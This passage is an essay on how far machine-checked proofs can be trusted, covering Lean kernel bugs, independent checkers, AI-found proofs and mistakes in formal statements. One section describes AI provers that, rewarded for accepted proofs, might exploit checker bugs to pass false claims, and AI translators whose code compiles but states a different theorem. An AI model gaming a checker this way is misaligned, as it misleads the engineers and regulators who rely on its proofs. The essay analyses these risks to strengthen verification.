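De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians trust prose proofs, despite such gaps, because of what other mathematicians do with them. They described a proof as a message to other mathematicians, who hear about it from a colleague, read it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. The same process exposes errors. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years until Heawood found the flaw.

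De Millo and colleagues thought this could never happen with formal proofs about programs. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody would read it, let alone explain it to a friend or adapt it for another program, so people could only accept it on blind faith or not at all. They also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so somebody has to translate them into formal language, and no formal proof can cover that step.

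Communications of the ACM printed letters in response to the paper as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Many of the writers were delighted, but Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs of programs, objected that the correctness of a theorem is not a matter for "a general election". He compared programmers who rely on testing to geometers before Euclid, who could only try out a theorem on a few diagrams. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport granted that the paper made excellent observations, but complained that it contrasted sensible engineering without verification with the views of verification's most naive supporters.

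Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) gave a fuller reply in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They agree that mathematics is a social activity, but see no conflict between this and formal checking. A proof both establishes that a theorem is true and explains why, and a computer can take over the first task while people concentrate on the second. On the unreadability of formal proofs, they cite W. D. Maurer's 1979 reply that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, because people trust the compiler. Maurer also accepted that the step from requirement to specification is informal, and said that a correctness proof needs both an informal and a formal part.

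Asperti and colleagues add that some proofs have become too large for the social process to check. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and said they believed it but couldn't check it completely.

De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that no program of realistic size would ever pass a verifier, as CompCert shows, but their account of how belief forms has held up better. Engineers had relied on Ljung's lemma and W-MSR for years before anyone formalised them, and their trust in the conclusions was largely justified, although years of reading and use had not closed the gaps in the proofs.

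One reason may be that everyday use mostly tests ordinary conditions. Noise that doubles forever into the past doesn't occur in practice, and the missing factor in the pendulum proof does no harm when $k_E$ is 1 or more. Safety claims are often about the unusual conditions that everyday use doesn't reach.

The social process also depends on readers, and De Millo and colleagues themselves say that mathematicians ignore most of the theorems published each year. A proof about one company's braking controller might have a handful of readers and never be reused, so it would gain little from that process. A machine check adds the most to proofs like this.

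### A mechanised proof for engineers to read

In *How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties*, Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues (2024) tried to make a machine-checked stability proof readable. Tan and Platzer had written the proof in KeYmaera X, a proof tool for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete steps. The paper explains it in terms familiar to control engineers, again using an inverted pendulum.

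The paper divides the proof into three parts. One part proves stability, using a region $V \le k$ that lies within ε of the resting point to find a δ for each ε. Another shows that runs get arbitrarily close to the resting point, because $V$ falls at no less than some fixed rate until they do. The last combines these results to show that once a run has come within δ, it stays within ε from then on. The paper also marks where a person has to supply an intermediate claim, and collects all the conditions on the pendulum and controller in one formula. An engineer can change the controller and rerun the proof to see whether it still succeeds.

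The example is simpler than it looks. KeYmaera X has trouble with trigonometric functions, so the paper replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, which is about 5 per cent too large at 30 degrees. The resulting system is linear, and an engineer can determine its stability from the signs of two coefficients. The paper reports no trial with engineers, so it is unclear how much the presentation helps.

Gleirscher and colleagues argue that a readable proof lets people judge whether the theorem fits the real problem. Their own example unintentionally supports this, because a reader can see that gravity has the wrong sign in the equation of motion. The gravity term is $-(g/l)\sin\theta$, where $l$ is the length of the rod, so it pulls the rod towards $\theta = 0$. That is correct for a pendulum hanging down, but the paper defines $\theta = 0$ as the upright position, and gravity pulls the rod away from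 upright.

The sign matters. For a one-metre rod, a controller that, together with friction, contributes $-\theta - \dot\theta$ to the angular acceleration satisfies the paper's conditions for stability. On a real inverted pendulum, gravity would contribute about $+9.81\,\theta$ near the top, far more than the controller's $-\theta$, so the rod would fall over. KeYmaera X could not have caught this, because the proof is valid for the equation it was given.

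## How far the checker can be trusted

In the pendulum example the error lay in the equation of motion, but proof assistants can have errors of their own. "Lean accepted it, so it is proved" takes six things for granted:

| Assumption | How it can fail | How an auditor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel is correct | A programming mistake lets an invalid proof through | Run the proof through kernels that other people wrote |
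| The logic and its standard axioms are consistent | They imply a contradiction, so every statement has a proof | Look for a consistency proof, and ask what it assumes |
| No proof is missing | `sorry` fills a gap, perhaps in an imported file | `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx` |
| Nobody added an axiom | An author assumed something that needed a proof | `#print axioms` lists the axiom by name |
| The kernel checked every calculation | Lean ran a calculation as compiled code and trusted the answer | `#print axioms` lists an axiom with `_native` in its name |
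| The screen shows the kernel's verdict | Code in the project adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or redefines the notation | Recheck the stored proof with a separate program |

An auditor cannot completely settle whether Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so any such proof must rely on assumptions from outside the theory. Mario Carneiro built a model of Lean's logic in set theory. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore imply one in that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

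### Rechecking a proof outside Lean

The command `#print axioms` is enough only when the author is honest, because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Tactics are a common example. A metaprogram can do anything an ordinary program can, including adding a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. Because `#print axioms` runs in the same process, its output is reliable only if the code that ran before it is.

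A tool called `lean4checker` reads the stored proofs and replays them through the kernel, which exposes theorems that the kernel didn't check the first time. However, The Lean Language Reference warns that the tool doesn't validate the format of the stored files, so an attacker could still craft corrupt files. For proofs that may be malicious, it recommends a stricter tool, `comparator`.

Suppose a company buys a controller and wants a proof of `stays_inside`, the interval theorem from earlier. The company writes a challenge file that defines `traj` and states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The supplier returns a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data, and examines that data outside the sandbox, where the supplier's code can no longer run. It checks that the theorem statement and all the definitions it depends on match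 the challenge, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. If the supplier had changed `traj` so that the state never moves, the comparison would fail.

The export also lets people check Lean proofs with kernels that share no code with the official one, which is written in C++. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently in Rust. Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean but follows the official kernel closely. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another written from scratch, but more likely to occur in one that copies its design.

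### The kernel bugs of July 2026

Two bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 tested this arrangement. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use that bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs them in separate processes, so the bug did not affect it.

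The other bug did get past comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, the statement that is never true, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

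*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to a missing check on nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel handles a nested type by generating an auxiliary one. Some types also have a phantom parameter, an argument that none of their contents use. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked the arguments supplied for them, and a nonsensical argument could lead to a proof of `False`. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because Lean checks these arguments before sending a definition to the kernel, but a metaprogram could skip that check by sending the definition directly.

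Nanoda did check that argument, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract a component from a structure. The proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these types is a port of the official code.

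De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. Evidence from the same weeks also supports this: Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel and found more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. Still, a second kernel offers less protection than multiplying the two kernels' small failure probabilities would suggest, because an attacker can look for bugs in both and combine them.

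### Kernels with their own correctness proofs

Lean's developers responded by adding kernels with correctness proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one such kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot include a proof of `False`. The proof could not have been completed if con-leche had contained the phantom-parameter bug.

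Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have hidden a mistake. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, which may have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages.

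Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The extra checks take little time for projects of ordinary size. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

### A false result from compiled code

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a different kind of flaw. It shows Lean's blue check marks next to a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The theorem is true, but the same trick would also have worked for 0 = 1.

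The trick relies on `native_decide`, a tactic for statements that a calculation can settle. The kernel can do such calculations, but slowly, so the tactic compiles and runs the calculation instead, then adds an axiom asserting the result. Trusting the proof then also requires trusting the compiler and the low-level code that replaces Lean's definitions.

One of those stand-ins, for a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text, was wrong. For a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returns the empty text because nothing is there, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. Lean's ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while compiled code "proved" that it was not. Any theorem follows from that contradiction.

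The kernel correctly derived the conclusion from a false axiom. Independent checkers have no access to Lean's compiler, so they could not have repeated the calculation and found the discrepancy. Comparator would still have rejected the proof if the auditor permitted only the three standard axioms. The quickest test is `#print axioms`, which Trail of Bits ran on the fake proof. It listed the three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name.

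All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the flaw. A developer proposed a fix for the part that affected memory safety about 90 minutes after the report, and it was merged about three hours after the report. The remaining mismatch took five days to fix, and version 4.34.0-rc1 contains the repair.

An engineer may have good reason to use compiled code, for example when a safety proof involves millions of arithmetic checks. The Lean Language Reference describes compiled code as generally trustworthy inside tactics written in good faith, such as `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers. But the proof then depends on the compiler, so a safety case that relies on it should list the compiler in the trusted base.

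### Coq's record

Many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out in a comment on the Collatz affair. Coq's developers keep in its source repository a public list of critical bugs, with the versions affected, who found each bug and an estimate of how easily someone could exploit it. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) puts the average at one critical bug a year.

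Two entries resemble the problems in Lean. Coq has a virtual machine that speeds up long calculations inside proofs, and it could once confuse two different values of a data type with more than 255 constructors, or basic forms. As with the text-cutting function, a fast evaluator produced a result that conflicted with the logic, which allowed a proof of `False`. But Coq treats the virtual machine as part of the kernel, so `Print Assumptions` listed nothing unusual. Lean's practice of recording each compiled calculation as an axiom is safer in this respect.

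Propositional extensionality, one of Lean's three standard axioms, had seemed harmless in Coq until users discovered in 2013 that it contradicted the rule Coq used to decide that a recursive function always finishes. The developers then tightened the rule. An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone has shown that even a familiar axiom is consistent with the particular proof assistant being used.

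Lean's kernel is not necessarily worse than Coq's, even though people found several bugs in it in a single month, compared with one a year in Coq. By 2026, AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and people were using them on Lean. Sozeau and colleagues also proved that a checker for much of Coq's logic is correct, assuming that every calculation in that logic finishes. Like con-leche's proof, theirs had to assume something that Coq cannot prove about itself.

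### Certifying a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and published it as Lean code. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

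The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces, goes through four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about Lean and mathematics, had set out earlier that month:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
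- The code proves that statement and no other. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file and compared it with Alpöge's theorem, using comparator and a similar function of con-leche.
- The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independently written checkers examined the export, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, publicly documented many of these checks. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. Lean4lean initially stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on computation steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced all 61.5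 billion bytes of the exported proof. This shows that everyone was checking the same proof.

Nobody had to follow the argument to carry out these steps. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "exceedingly likely to be correct" but noted that no human yet understood it. In effect, the communities used a day of computing in place of the years of refereeing that the Kepler conjecture received.

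A shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November and also passed computer checks, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line per second would take about 21 hours, and understanding it would take far longer. Its main value is that mathematicians can study it. It adds little evidence that the theorem is true, since several kernels had already accepted the longer version.

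AI-written proofs can often be shortened. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how much shorter a proof could become if its author proved each repeated piece once and reused it. Proofs in Mathlib achieve 73 per cent of the possible saving, while the OpenAI proofs in the study achieve only 31 per cent. Many intermediate claims in the OpenAI proofs are also unnecessary.

The size of a proof limits who can repeat the check. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt, at Anthropic's request, to examine the company's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first computer ran out of memory, and compiling the code took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says that the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds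 50 million lines. A regulator who cannot repeat the check must take the developer's word that it succeeded, and so loses much of the benefit of a machine-checkable proof.

### When an AI optimises for acceptance

The Lean Language Reference treats any unreviewed AI-generated proof as potentially malicious. A proof can be malicious in this sense without the model intending to deceive, if its developers reward it for proofs that pass or run it many times and keep whatever passes.

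Suppose one in a million attempts to prove a false claim triggers a bug in the checker and is accepted. A person who makes ten attempts then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a bogus proof accepted, while a system that makes a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. If the system's developers then train its model on the accepted proofs, later attempts will trigger the bug more often.

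Honest mistakes also tend not to trigger kernel bugs. Both kernel bugs of July 2026 required a metaprogram that sends malformed definitions to the kernel, and an engineer who misremembers an inequality does not write one by accident. An AI that searches widely enough might, because it would get the same score for such a program as for a proof.

The danger is greatest when a genuine proof is very hard to find or, because the claim is false, does not exist. The Collatz conclusion was suspicious because most mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true. A bogus proof that a braking controller is safe would give the people who commissioned it the result they hoped for, so they might have no reason to examine it further.

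Comparator addresses much of this concern, as long as somebody other than the AI writes the challenge file. Keeping at least one kernel out of the loop that trains or selects the model also makes sense, because repeated attempts tend to expose weaknesses in whichever checkers supply the score. A kernel outside that loop provides a more independent check. Both the kernels and the sandbox need to be current, since only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the Collatz proof.

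### Checker errors compared with other errors

Nobody has good statistics on how often proof assistants accept false theorems. People found the July bugs and the compiled-code flaw through deliberately absurd results or searches for bugs, and the accounts of them mention no ordinary theorem that anyone had to withdraw. When an honest author writes a proof using only the standard axioms, a checker error is therefore very unlikely.

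Mismatches between the code and the claim are much easier to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena Project counts around 38, or 13 per cent, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main results, so these are not failed proofs. But a reader who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong in these cases, even if the kernel worked correctly.

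The ranking can change when somebody accepts an AI-written proof based only on the check marks, because the model may have found a way around the checker. Once comparator and several up-to-date kernels have accepted the proof, an exploit would need a flaw that all the kernels share, or one in comparator or its sandbox. At that point, an auditor would do better to read the definitions than to run another kernel.

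## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel can check a proof because logic has a rule for every permitted step, but no rule determines whether a definition captures the intended concept. When an author defines `Stable`, Lean checks that the expression is well formed and then treats the name as an abbreviation for it. The kernel cannot test whether the expression matches the textbook meaning of "stable".

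A small slip can make a false claim provable. The textbook definition of stability requires the starting distance δ to be positive. If someone types $\delta \ge 0$ instead of $\delta > 0$, then $\delta = 0$ always works, because no state is less than zero distance from the resting point, so there are no runs to check. Every resting point of every system then counts as "stable", including a pole balanced on its end with no controller. The proof uses only the standard axioms, and independent kernels will accept it.

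A faithful statement can still describe the wrong system, like the pendulum whose gravity had the wrong sign, but that is a separate problem.

### Four common mistakes

A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses cannot all hold, because it then applies to nothing. Mei and Douglas (2026) describe an example in *Beyond LLM Judge*, from their Lean version of a standard reference work on mathematical functions. The original lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quadrant of the complex plane by increasing absolute value, but the Lean statement assumed a list of all these zeros with increasing real parts. No such list exists, because the real parts come arbitrarily close to zero and so none is the smallest. Since the assumption is contradictory, Lean could derive the stated formula or any other from it. All the AI models that compared the two versions judged the translation faithful.

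The definitions can also be impossible to satisfy. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a Lean-checked result in geometry, acknowledges that its formal definitions might not describe any space. Constructing one example in Lean would rule this out, but nobody has done so.

A definition can be weaker than its name suggests. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the example of a sorting function that is proved only to return a list of the same length. A function that returns its input unchanged meets that specification. A theorem's statement can also be empty. An early draft of *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), a formalisation of Spinoza's philosophy, contained a theorem named as if it showed that one proposition could not be derived from another, but its statement was just `True`. The author later removed it as "Lean-as-rhetoric".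 AI translators produce similarly empty statements. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of algebra problems, lists "there exists an x such that True" among the patterns to look for. *Sage* (2026) warns against translating a yes-or-no question as "P or not P", because excluded middle proves that without answering the question.

Translators also drop cases. A problem may require a proof of an inequality and the conditions for equality, while the Lean version contains only the inequality. In a safety claim, the dropped case might be start-up or a sensor failure.

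The remaining mistake is overlooking a library convention. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. In Mathlib, the real square root of −1, the logarithm of 0, and the inverse of any non-invertible matrix are also 0.

### A collision that counts as safe

In Lean, 1/0 equals 0. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, and the alternative would be to require a proof at every division that the denominator is nonzero. Mathematicians who use Lean instead state that condition in the theorems that need it.

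Suppose an engineer wants a vehicle to stay at least 0.1 metres from an obstacle, and writes this as "1/distance is at most 10".

```lean
import Mathlib

def SafeOld (d : ℝ) : Prop := 1 / d ≤ 10

theorem collision_is_safe : SafeOld 0 := by norm_num [SafeOld]
```

On paper, the formula excludes a distance of 0 because 1/0 has no value. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the formula becomes 0 ≤ 10, which is true. Suppose a vehicle starts 5 metres from a wall, moves 1 metre closer at each step and stops on impact. Its distances are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which all satisfy `SafeOld`, so Lean would accept a proof that this vehicle is always safe. A continuous-time model would expose the mistake, because the vehicle would have to pass through distances between 0 and 0.1, where 1/d exceeds 10.

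The repair is to state the distance directly.

```lean
def SafeNew (d : ℝ) : Prop := 1 / 10 ≤ d

theorem collision_is_unsafe : ¬ SafeNew 0 := by norm_num [SafeNew]

theorem same_if_positive (d : ℝ) (pos : 0 < d) :
    SafeOld d ↔ SafeNew d := by
  unfold SafeOld SafeNew
  rw [div_le_iff₀ pos]
  constructor <;> intro h <;> linarith
```

The last theorem shows that the two definitions agree at every positive distance, so the repair changes nothing else that matters. An engineer who prefers the original formula can write `0 < d ∧ 1 / d ≤ 10`.

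The same convention sometimes helps to expose a missing hypothesis. Mejari and colleagues estimate an unknown parameter θ by dividing a measurement $y = \varphi\theta$ by the known input φ. If φ is 0, Lean evaluates the estimate to 0 whatever θ is, so the claim that the estimate equals θ is false and cannot be proved until the author adds the hypothesis $\varphi \ne 0$. The convention is dangerous when the default value satisfies the claim, as 0 satisfies "at most 10".

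Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such hazards in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. They checked about 10,000 statements across 13 versions of these collections and got 4,833 warnings. Of these, 1,518 concerned a division whose denominator their tool could not prove to be nonzero. Most warnings only flag a possible defect, but for 398 of the 4,833 the tool had mechanical proof of one. Half of those 398 came from one collection that declared its problems as axioms.

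### McCann's governance theorems

"Stable" has a textbook definition to compare with. "Governed", as applied to an AI system, does not, so a reader has to take the author's definition as it stands. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, presents five results about Mashin, a platform for running AI workflows. Three have proofs in Coq:

- Every program run through the platform's governance layer satisfies a safety predicate.
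- The same holds at every level of a tower in which machines oversee other machines.
- Four basic operations (code, reason, memory and call) suffice to build any discrete intelligent system.

The other two, a standard form for programs and the necessity of an opaque component such as a language model, are proved on paper. The paper counts 454 theorems in 36 modules, with no gaps. Mashin, the company, lists 548 in 32 modules on its code page. Neither count shows what the theorems mean.

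The safety predicate, `gov_safe`, applies to a program modelled as a tree of possible events. Some events are governance checks, which return yes or no. Others are inputs and outputs (I/O), through which the program affects the outside world. A flag, initially false, records whether I/O is allowed. Two rules govern it:

- I/O may happen only while the flag is true, and the flag stays true afterwards.
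- Any governance check sets the flag to true, whatever the answer.

Nothing ever sets the flag back to false, so the predicate requires only that some check come before the first I/O. `gov_safe` therefore holds for a program that requests permission to send an email, is refused, sends it anyway and then deletes a database without requesting permission.

McCann's governance layer is stricter than the main theorem's predicate requires. It runs four checks before each action and loops forever if one fails, so the action never happens. But the theorem would also hold for a layer that ran the checks and ignored the results. A separate Coq theorem, which proves that no I/O occurs when the interpreter's specification denies an action, is closer to the ordinary meaning of "governed". A predicate that recorded the results and reset the flag after each action would be better still. The layer as defined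 should satisfy it, so a stronger theorem can probably be proved.

The definitions already contain much of the conclusion. Programs in the model have a type that lets them request actions but never perform I/O, and only the governance layer turns a request into I/O, after its checks. It follows almost directly that no I/O comes before the first check, although the 213-line proof is needed to extend this to programs that run forever. McCann also proves that the predicate rejects a program that performs I/O with no check. This shows that the predicate isn't trivially true, but a program that ignores a refusal would have been a harder test.

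The tower theorem repeats the main one, because the definition of a machine at level *n* is the same for every *n* and contains nothing about one machine overseeing another. McCann acknowledges this, calling it a design achievement rather than a deep mathematical one.

The result about the four operations is more substantive, since the Coq proof shows that they can simulate any computer program. Extending this to "any discrete intelligent system" is an interpretation.

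The paper's argument for an opaque component does not work. It relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program answers factual questions correctly. This does not imply that no transparent program answers them correctly. The argument avoids this problem by including the undecidable question among the tasks, but then a language model could not do all the tasks either, because it is computable, as the paper accepts.

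### How faithfully AI models translate

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. They tested this criterion on 59 translations by another system, and it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54.

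Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2 with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent were judged faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors, nearly a quarter of all the statements. Access to the error messages partly explains the gap, since on average it raised the share that compiled by 49.3 percentage points but the share judged faithful by only 27.2. An agent that revises its code until the errors disappear may end up stating a different theorem from the one intended.

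Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each with one attempt and no tools, produced code that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3 per cent from each. Two AI models then reviewed the 54 rejections more closely and attributed only 4 to translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations again, so the true error rate could be higher. Both translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

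As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less reliable. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of translations are unfaithful, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct, but the figure falls to 8 per cent if only 1 per cent of translations are unfaithful.

Mei and Douglas tried to improve the judging. They combined AI review with two mechanical checks, one that evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points and one that looks for vacuous statements. On three sets of labelled translations, the combination let through fewer errors than GPT-5.5 judging alone, but also flagged more correct statements:

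| Test set | Errors among accepted: GPT-5.5 | Errors among accepted: combined | Correct ones flagged: GPT-5.5 | Correct ones flagged: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The special-functions set comes from their own project and includes errors they planted, so the result there may flatter the method.

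Wu, Liang and Yang (2026) report in *FARMS* that their system accepted 157 of 171 translations of statements from numerical mathematics. AI reviewers within the system made those decisions, so the acceptance rate also needs careful interpretation. Their review matters because a translation can compile without matching the textbook. For example, one first translation compiled although it relied on log 0 = 0 in a case where the textbook's formula had no value.

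These measurements mostly concern established mathematics, for which Mathlib already has many of the definitions. A claim about a new AI system usually needs new definitions, so translators may do worse on such claims.

### Remedies and their limits

The most convincing remedy is to prove that a new definition is equivalent to a familiar one. Doll and Shames define stability abstractly, using filters, and prove in Lean that for a single point this is equivalent to the textbook ε-δ definition. They do the same for stability of a compact set. A reader can then check the short textbook version instead. If the abstract definition had allowed the equivalent of δ = 0, the proof would have failed. This remedy needs a trusted definition to compare with, and there is none for "governed".

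An example that satisfies a theorem's hypotheses shows that the theorem is not vacuous. For `stays_inside`, $a = 1/2$ and $x_0 = r = 1$ is enough. But the example may be too easy, such as a vehicle that never moves. Examples that ought to fail are just as useful, though they also need to be chosen well. `SafeOld` correctly accepts a distance of 1 and rejects 0.05, and only the test at 0 reveals the mistake.

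Authors can also try to prove the negation of a statement or search for a counterexample, which can reveal an error in the source. One textbook that Wu and colleagues used claims that a certain way of sampling minimises the expected squared error of an approximate matrix product. The Lean translation was accurate, but an AI reviewer found a small example where the recommended sampling has an error of 4 and another choice has an error of 1. These checks only catch false statements. A safety theorem that is too weak is true, so its negation can't be proved. This mistake is more dangerous because the theorem itself can be proved.

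Mei and Douglas check for contradictory hypotheses by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. They built this check after a review found contradictory hypotheses in the Fresnel proof. The check requires a finished proof and can miss contradictions that the proof doesn't use.

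Two people can formalise the same claim independently and then try to prove the versions equivalent. If they fail, the versions may differ in meaning, or the proof may just be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent, leaving the rest undecided. Agreement is weaker evidence when both people overlooked the same problem, for example if both wrote 1/d without considering d = 0. AI models may make similar mistakes to each other, so a second model may be a less independent check than a second person.

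The remaining remedy is expert review. Every other remedy also depends on it at some point, since somebody has to recognise the textbook definition or choose the instance. But experts disagree. One translation in the study by Zhang and colleagues stated that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample in Mathlib, which defines the inverse of zero as zero. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In two other cases, the majority accepted a translation that Lean checks later showed to be wrong.

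A review also goes out of date. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that marks a theorem "verified" when its proof passes the machine checks, and "audited" only after a mathematician has read the statement. The tool removes the "audited" mark whenever the theorem, its annotation or any project file it depends on changes. Editing `SafeNew`, for example, changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even though the text of those theorems stays the same.

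## From a proved model to a running system

The theorem `stays_inside` is about a system that follows $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k$ exactly, and no physical device does. If the state is a room's deviation from its target temperature, then draughts, sunlight and open doors affect it too. An engineer can add these influences to the model as a disturbance $d_k$, an unknown push at each step whose size never exceeds a bound $w$:

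$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + d_k, \qquad |d_k| \le w .$$

If $|x_k| \le r$, then $|x_{k+1}| \le |a|\,r + w$, so the interval $[-r, r]$ is invariant whenever $|a|\,r + w \le r$. Otherwise it is not invariant, because a push of size $w$ away from zero can take a run from the edge of the interval to a distance of $|a|\,r + w$ from zero, which is greater than $r$.

With $a = 1$ the condition becomes $r + w \le r$, which is false for every positive $w$, so no interval is invariant, as the earlier example of a steady push of 0.01 showed. With $a = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$, the condition holds only if $r$ is at least 1. The original theorem implies that a run starting at 0.5 stays within 0.5, but under a steady push of 0.1 that run moves to 0.55 in one step and then gradually approaches 1.

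The new theorem describes more devices than the old one, but it still depends on the bound, which in Lean would be a hypothesis such as `hd : ∀ k, |d k| ≤ w`. The kernel can't check whether the draughts in January stay within that bound, so the engineer has to measure them.

### What else a model can leave out

Suppose the factor $a$ comes from a controller. At each step it measures the deviation $x_k$ and applies the correction $-c\,x_k$, so that $x_{k+1} = (1-c)\,x_k$. Choosing $c = 0.1$ gives $a = 0.9$.

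Some effects that the model omits behave like extra disturbances. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 degrees, the correction can be wrong by 0.05. If the controller rounds its correction to the nearest 0.01 degrees, that adds up to 0.005 of error. Adding both errors to the draughts of 0.1 raises the bound $w$ to 0.155, and the smallest invariant interval grows from $r = 1$ to $r = 1.55$.

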